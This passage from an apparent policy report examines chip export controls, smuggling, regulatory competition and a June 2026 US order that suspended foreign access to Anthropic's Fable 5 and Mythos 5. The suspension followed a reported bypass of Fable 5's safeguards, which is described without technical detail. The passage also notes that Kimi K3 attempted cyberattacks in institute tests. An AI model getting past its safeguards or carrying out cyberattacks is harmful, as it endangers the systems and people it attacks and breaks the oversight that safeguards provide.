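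This argument is persuasive about agreements to slow AI down, but less so about duties to test a model for help with pathogens or to protect its weights from theft, because a government has selfish reasons to want both. No state gains from a model that helps its own citizens make a virus. Koonin makes a similar exception, favouring narrow agreements on biological and chemical weapons and on attacks against nuclear command systems, where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few.

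The third reason is that AI benefits so many people. Few people outside the military lose anything when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers all lose something if it gives up better AI. Koonin doubts that any administration could resist these groups for long. He thinks the American backlash against AI doesn't help those who want restraint, because it is mostly about hiring, policing and data centres' energy use rather than whether the country should lead in development.

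But most of the rules now in force don't require anyone to give up better AI. A farmer, for example, loses nothing when a model refuses to explain how to spread anthrax. The objection is stronger when an ability is both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, because a rule that weakened it would upset the many well-paid people who do this work.

Koonin would still make developers in the United States keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents, and let a government body inspect them in confidence. He also wants governments to protect critical infrastructure against AI attacks and to fund research into how models work internally. In his view, domestic oversight can hold companies within a country to account but can't limit what the rest of the world builds. That is a serious objection to the claim that no country will suffer harm from any model.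 It is much less serious for the weaker claim about safety in use, because American oversight can reach the companies that make many of the models people use.

### Chips, data centres and money

The best reply to Koonin is that frontier training still depends on things governments can count, including money. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend roughly $764 billion in 2026, mainly on AI infrastructure, and China's four largest technology companies to spend about $102 billion. Few others could pay for a frontier data centre.

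Chips are an even tighter limit on Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China's computing capacity to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of the 2027 figure coming from chips designed in the United States. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports these estimates along with one from Epoch AI. Epoch expected Huawei's 2026 chips to have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia shipped, mainly because China lacks enough high-bandwidth memory. The US government can't easily inspect Chinese developers, but it has some control over the chips they train on.

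The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule has four main parts:

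1. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
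2. The limit applies to a single site or to several sites that work together as one.
3. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A data centre that can't or won't say who owns its customers counts as a warning sign, which the supplier must resolve before shipping.
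4. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

The limit is low enough to constrain training, since 750 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A company could rent slightly fewer than 750 chips at each of 20 data centres, but if it linked them to train one model, the rule would probably apply to their combined total. However, 750 chips are more than enough to run a finished model or remove its safeguards.

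The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. Courts may have to decide whether the rule is lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules don't cover computing power provided as a service, and had supported a bill to expand its authority.

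The rule's stated aim is national security, and it can lower the chance of a severe event only by keeping a Chinese developer's models weaker for longer. Even if it works perfectly, it won't make the developer more careful, and it would slow a conscientious Chinese company as much as a reckless one.

### How well the controls hold

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite the earlier controls, China had received the equivalent of 660,000 smuggled H100s by the end of 2025, or about a third of its computing power. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

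The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. They discounted cases that might be false or overstated, then scaled up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave roughly 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both rest on guesses about hidden activity. The detection rate alone could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

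Trade statistics are also consistent with chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. On a smaller scale, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts.

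Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Grunewald also cites Chinese financial filings that describe Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings.

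Large numbers of chips evade the controls, but the controls still limit China's computing power. If smuggled chips were a third of China's supply in 2025, they raised it 50% above what the country obtained legally, still far from enough to match the United States. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, modelled two futures. In one, the United States firmly stops smuggling and unlicensed renting of chips and withdraws its licences for H200 chips. Its lead over China in available computing power then doubles in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. In the other, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers, and its lead shrinks to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy somewhere between the two is most likely.

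Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the controls have failed to achieve their own aim. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening. They think the restrictions may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. If that is right, chip controls could increase cross-border harm, because a downloaded model is much harder to supervise than a hosted one. But nobody knows how small the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese companies also have other reasons to publish weights, such as winning foreign users who might not trust a service hosted in China.

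### How far behind the outsiders are

Most estimates of China's lag fall between six and nine months. The IFP's figure is about 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's seven. It comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. These estimates are also a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail closed ones, since several of the best Chinese models are open-weight.

The IFP's calculation also suggests why the gap is so short. Heffernan reports the IFP's finding that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers, which alone would imply a lead of around 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models. China rejects the accusation of distillation.

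Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling added equally to the lead, each would add a little over three months. On that assumption, the strict enforcement that Rhodium Group modelled would gain about three months in 2027, or perhaps half that with distillation. Three months could help a power company repair its software, but it would not stop a dangerous ability from spreading.

If a company keeps its best model in-house, distillers can't train on its answers. By the same calculation, outsiders might then take closer to 13 months than 6.5 to match an ability that no public model has. A development rule that required companies to detect bulk copying of answers, or to delay releasing an unusually dangerous model, could therefore lengthen the lead without restricting chips.

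Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July 2026, shows how close developers outside the rules have come to the frontier. Moonshot published the weights soon after the release. The model was close to the leading American models in general use, but the British and American institutes found it well behind in cyberattacks. A single estimate of the lag in months hides this difference. For cross-border harm, the lag in cyber and biological abilities matters most, and tests of everyday questions are a poor measure of either.

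A lag also delays dangerous capabilities but doesn't limit how dangerous they become. If an American model becomes able to attack a power grid in January and open-weight models are seven months behind, anyone may be able to download that ability by August. Further advances in American models by then will protect the grid only if its operators have used those models to strengthen its defences.

### What China's rules cover

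Graylin and Rosenwasser show that China regulates its AI developers, though people who fear that regulation will hand China the lead often assume it doesn't. China has had rules for recommendation algorithms since 2021, for synthetic media since 2022 and for generative AI since 2023. By the end of 2025, developers had completed the required filing for more than 700 models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that China's review before release is stricter in practice than anything in the United States, and that the industry has still grown quickly.

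They also argue that if China put having the most capable models above everything else, it wouldn't have discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. But China may have been planning for a longer race, in which depending on American chips would be a weakness.

But because these rules are about services for the Chinese public, they do much less to regulate a model that a company uses only internally or publishes for foreigners to download. A filing also doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways. Moonshot is subject to these rules because it offers Kimi to the public in China, yet Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks in the institutes' tests.

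Some Chinese developers have made their own safety promises. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined Western developers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 in promising to publish a safety framework. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that sets warning levels for severe risks and red lines at which development or release should stop. These documents resemble those of American companies, and a company can likewise ignore them where no law requires it to follow them. The laboratory also does not make China's most widely used models.

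In the five-developer example, a large Chinese company probably falls between the four safe developers and the reckless fifth. The Chinese government can already hold back a product, so it could extend its checks to cyber and biological risks without creating a new system. A small group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model resembles the fifth developer much more closely, and no government's filing system covers it.

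### Have developers moved?

Regulatory competition happens when companies can choose between countries' rules and governments adjust their rules to attract or keep those companies. Koonin contrasts AI developers with banks, which have to accept supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, spread its work over several countries or publish its weights.

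Developers have threatened to leave over regulation. In May 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules were too strict. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites this report as an example of companies using competition to resist regulation. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its threat was to stop selling in Europe, which is different from moving the company. A GovAI study found that developers do delay releases, though mostly because of data protection law.

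It is much harder to find a frontier developer that has moved its headquarters or training to escape a safety rule. Moving would be expensive and would do little to avoid the EU's rules, which apply to products sold there wherever the developer is based. Under the November chip rule, an American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would also lose the exception for companies based in the United States and need a licence to import its own advanced chips. This dependence on chips gives the United States a hold over AI developers similar to the one that charters and deposit insurance give it over banks.

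This record is weak evidence about the future, because the rules so far have given companies little reason to leave. The American laws mostly require developers to write down their practices and follow them. A rule that let officials block a release for six months would be a much stronger test of whether companies would move.

Computing has moved, however. When the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, Chinese developers rented them in Southeast Asia. According to ServerNews, the IFP estimated that they had remote access to foreign chips equivalent to a million H100s in 2026, and expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027 if nothing changed. So a strict enough rule can push part of AI development into countries with looser rules, at least when companies can do the work over the internet without moving. The United States took about four years to extend its chip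 restrictions to those countries.

### Governments that relax their rules

Governments have changed their AI policies more readily than companies have relocated. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Abiri notes never became law. Its supporters argued that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that sought to override state AI laws. His June 2026 order on reviewing new models explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Koonin reports that it replaced a more ambitious draft, which Trump had withdrawn because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership.

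Fear of rivals is part of the reason, as the people making these decisions have said. American officials have also made this argument abroad. Vice President Vance warned the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and Abiri says the administration pressed allies to loosen their rules too. Relaxing rules in one producing country can therefore weaken protection in others, even if no company relocates.

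The European evidence is more mixed. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. They also note that a revised law on defective products makes AI developers strictly liable as manufacturers, and that member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. The EU also postponed its duties on high-risk systems but let those on frontier developers take effect on time. Europe appears to have cut back more on rules for using AI than on rules for developing it.

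American states passed laws on frontier AI despite their federal government's opposition. Illinois passed its law in May 2026, five months after the federal order against such laws, and included an audit duty that California had dropped. One would expect each new law to be weaker than the last if states were competing mainly to attract developers, but Illinois had few frontier developers to lose and so risked little by being strict. The pressure to relax rules is strongest in the countries and states that host the companies, and those are the places whose rules the claim relies on.

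For years the leading American companies said they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. But in June 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed compulsory tests before release and government power to block unsafe models. His support is a reason to doubt that regulation must drive developers away, though a company that already tests thoroughly may also hope that a testing rule will burden its competitors more.

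### Whether to regulate first

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that removing rules speeds up innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure.

He counters the first with Stanford figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gives up lasting safety for a brief advantage. But the gap hasn't closed since. Heffernan puts it at 2.7% in March 2026, based on which answers people prefer, and the lead in cyber abilities is wider. American developers seem to keep renewing a short lead.

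On the second point, he says that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that emission standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Most of the research he cites is about environmental law, and one review found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is better evidence that regulation does little damage than that it speeds up innovation.

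His third point is that removing the rules would harm the security of the country that removed them as well as that of its rivals. He expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda at first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

Koonin takes the opposite view of unilateral rules. He thinks it matters a great deal who leads AI development, and he would prefer companies in democracies, with some duty of openness. In his view, a rule that slows only Western developers would let people who answer to nobody take the lead.

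Koonin and Abiri both rely on the fact that AI abilities spread quickly, but it weakens both their arguments. If rivals catch up within months, the lead Koonin wants to protect is worth less, and the rules Abiri wants would protect the world for only a few months, until developers outside them had equally capable models.

In a hypothetical case, two governments each host one developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster that would hit both countries. Regulating a developer would cut its chance to 0.5%. The yearly risk to each country is about 4% if neither government regulates, 2.5% if one does and 1% if both do. Each government therefore lowers its own country's yearly risk by about 1.5 percentage points when it regulates, whatever the other does.

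Now suppose that regulating also makes a country less competitive. If its government judges that loss to be smaller than 1.5 points of risk, it should regulate without waiting for the other. If the loss is worth between 1.5 and 3 points, neither government will regulate alone, although both would be better off if both did. Abiri calls this trap mutually assured deregulation, and an agreement is the way out. Above 3 points, neither government would want the rules even if the other adopted them. Abiri thinks the loss is small, and Koonin thinks military competition makes it large.

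How much of their lead the leading developers would lose depends mostly on how long a rule delays them. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the federal review of new American models as lasting 30 days. If the review were compulsory and held up every release for a month, an American lead of 6.5 months would shrink to 5.5. Developers wouldn't lose another month with each new model, because they could train the next one while officials tested the last. A six-month halt to training would use up almost the whole lead.

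Supporters of a longer slowdown respond that the United States can accept slowing its own developers only if it slows China's at the same time, so they want strict chip controls alongside safety rules at home. Rhodium Group associates this argument with Anthropic and with American officials who favour tight controls. The approach would reduce the disadvantage of regulating first, but it relies on controls that smugglers have so far evaded on a large scale. It also gives China more reason to distrust the AI safety talks that might lead both countries to slow down.

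## When a national safety decision cuts off users abroad

The claim's seventh condition is that other countries keep access to the regulated models. European law has sometimes delayed releases in Europe, but in June 2026 people everywhere lost access to two American models because of a decision in Washington.

### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers exploit them.

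On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

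A second letter, on 26 June, let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Mythos 5 came back more slowly outside the United States. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it to foreign partners, but was still coordinating with the government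 about which of them should have it.

### How using a chatbot became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

The letter covered foreigners inside the United States by treating their access as a "deemed export". If a company in Boston shows controlled source code to a Kenyan engineer on a work visa, the law can treat that as an export to Kenya, even though the code has not left the building. Lutnick's letter applied the same reasoning to a Kenyan who typed a question into Fable 5.

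Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model counts as a deemed export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers but not its weights or code. The department could reply that rivals can still copy the model's abilities by distillation. But the department's rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can, with much work, recover the source code from it.

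The department's own past opinions also complicate its case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. However, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, so a court may have to decide.

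### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

The letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials worried that the workaround could give the public the hacking abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos 5's approved users.

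In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that someone had got past a safeguard but said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. It later tested eight other models on the most serious finding in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. All eight, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

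If that is right, cutting off foreign users from Fable 5 did little to contain the risk, because they could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product. The government hasn't published its evidence, and a narrow bypass might have been a warning of broader ones. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

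The repair gives some support to the idea that one country's decision can make a model safer everywhere. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and applied it when restoring Fable 5 worldwide. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which affects users everywhere.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved list

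OpenAI faced similar restrictions without a legal order. Two White House offices asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such an approval process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It widened the preview to other countries in early July and launched the model publicly on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission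 to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A White House official disputed that OpenAI had needed permission (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026).

The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, connected the two at a congressional hearing in July, saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

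It had become normal to release the models best at hacking only to approved users. In September, Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, only to Glasswing partners. The table shows when various groups could use or test these models.

| Group | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Mythos Preview, an earlier version | Published its tests in April |
| | Fable 5 | Helped test the safeguards before the June launch |
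| | Mythos 5.1 | None before the September launch |
| | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tested before the September launch |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | Offered in early June, blocked on 12 June, began testing in September |
| Approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| About 20 approved companies | GPT-5.6 | From 26 June |
| General public worldwide | Fable 5 | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July |
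| | GPT-5.6 | From 9 July |

For the public, the interruption was short and affected Americans as much as anyone. Access was less equal for organisations that defend computer networks. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 more than two months after the approved American organisations got it back. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1 when its testing began, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The same article says that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the launch but gave it to comparable American organisations.

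### Why a careful regulator might exclude foreigners

A national regulator answers to its own public, so it can reduce risk at home while imposing large costs on people abroad. In the invented example below, a fault in a model will take a month to repair. Costs are in millions of dollars and include damage from attacks and lost work.

| Choice during the repair | Cost at home | Cost abroad | Total |
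|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on for everyone | 120 | 150 | 270 |
| Exclude foreigners | 30 | 310 | 340 |
| Switch it off for everyone | 90 | 300 | 390 |

A regulator that counts only costs at home will exclude foreign users, even though leaving the model on would be cheapest for the world as a whole. It can do this without being hostile or careless. But if the attacks were bad enough that leaving the model on would cost other countries more than $310 million, those countries would be better off excluded, because exclusion would also keep the model from most of their attackers.

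People who lose access to a model will usually switch to another one. In June, many could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 but was less capable. Anyone who switched to a downloaded model would have had no hosting company watching for misuse. Even a good substitute would pose a problem for a hospital in Nairobi if its doctors had tested only Fable 5 on local patients. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check whether they need a new review before switching, which is sensible but hard to do overnight.

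The effect of a cutoff on cross-border harm depends largely on who loses access. A criminal who can't use Mythos 5 is less of a danger to everyone, including Kenyans. But a Kenyan bank that can't use it will find the flaws in its own software more slowly, while attackers can use any other model that is good enough.

### The case for the order and the case against it

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, presents the case for acting quickly. If officials think a fault may have exposed a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. Stopping access to a hosted model is less drastic because the company can restore it. The controls lasted 18 days. If the government had waited for proof and the fault had been serious, nobody could have undone any attacks made in the meantime.

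This argument supports a temporary shutdown better than it supports the order Lutnick wrote. American criminals can exploit a weakness in a filter as easily as foreign criminals can. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied while leaving the faulty version running for U.S. citizens and permanent residents in the country. Excluding foreigners makes more sense as a defense against foreign intelligence services, but the order did not distinguish between a British hospital and the Chinese army.

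Critics also objected to the secrecy. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked what standard the department had applied, what tests it had relied on and whether unrestricted models had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to.

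Without published reasons, outsiders could easily suspect other motives. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks after the decision make a grudge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation, but they don't show that the decision was sound.

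Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes also weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. AISI, for example, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards only weeks before. Excluding such testers while a company repairs a fault removes some of the people best able to check the repair.

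Anthropic already supported government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law set out a fair process. The two sides therefore differed mainly over how serious a fault must be and who must prove it.

### How allied governments responded

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance", though the quote seems to come from a single source who spoke to the *Telegraph*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for one ally.

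The European Commission opened talks with Washington. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). French leaders called for faster support for Mistral. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, recommended reserving part of Europe's publicly funded computing power for frontier research (*Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also warned that running American models in French data centres wouldn't stop Washington from switching them off.

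The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argued that Europeans shouldn't read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He said it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*).

Governments have talked about alternatives, but there is much less evidence that anyone has adopted them because of the order. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points to French and German intelligence agencies that replaced software from the American company Palantir. But that is a different product, and there is no evidence that the June order caused the change. The Commission had announced a package of support for European chips and cloud computing before the order. Its July plan includes secure access to advanced models and better facilities for testing them, which suggests that the Commission still expects to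 rely on foreign models.

The German Marshall Fund also cites reports that the restrictions helped AI developers in Asia and that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did. But Chinese models were already popular with programmers, so their later success can't be credited to this episode.

Still, the order gave governments a good reason to want open-weight models, because foreign officials cannot switch off a copy that a ministry has downloaded. Regulators cannot recall that copy either, so if countries turn to such models for fear of losing access, a safety decision in one country could leave more of the world's AI use outside any country's supervision.

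### What say other countries have

If Kenya's health ministry had wanted to object in June, it would have had no representative in Congress who could write to Lutnick for it, and no treaty entitling it to notice or an explanation. Even Britain reportedly tried without success.

Countries without frontier developers differ in bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make or design equipment and components that the AI chip industry needs, so the US government wants their cooperation on export controls. The EU has a large market and can fine American companies. Kenya has neither advantage, so it would depend much more on a forum that gave it a formal role.

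| Forum | Could Kenya take part? | What it could have done in June |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Yes, with every other UN member | Discuss the order, but not change it; it first met in July |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Yes, Kenya has joined its tests | Compare test results, if members had access to the models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Possibly, as a member | Nothing; it did not yet exist, and it has no authority over Washington |
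| G7 | Only as a guest | Negotiate access for a few allies |

The G7, a group of large rich democracies, came closest to dealing with access directly. At its June summit in France, some participants tried to negotiate a scheme to give "trusted partners" the most capable models. At the summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also called for a US-led international coalition to set binding safety standards. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become crises. Any of these would help Europe more than Africa, and Chatham House expects a trusted-partners scheme to increase fears of a security gap between its members and other countries.

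Chatham House would rather use the UN dialogue to build cooperation among regional groups and middle powers. The dialogue has the widest membership, but the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries. A global agreement on frontier AI would have little effect without the United States, which hosts most of the developers.

Foreign governments could help write the standard in advance, but giving every country a vote on each emergency order would be unworkable. Officials may have only hours to act, and consulting almost 200 governments would probably alert attackers to the fault. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack,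 and how easily others can find it.

The first of these questions has different answers in different places. A bank in New York can pay experts to repair a flaw within days of its discovery, while a small hospital in Kenya may run the same faulty software for years. A bypass that adds little danger in New York could therefore be serious in Kenya. Kenyan officials could point this out while companies and governments are still writing the standard. They could also ask for prompt notice when a model goes offline and continued access for their own approved cyber defenders during repairs.
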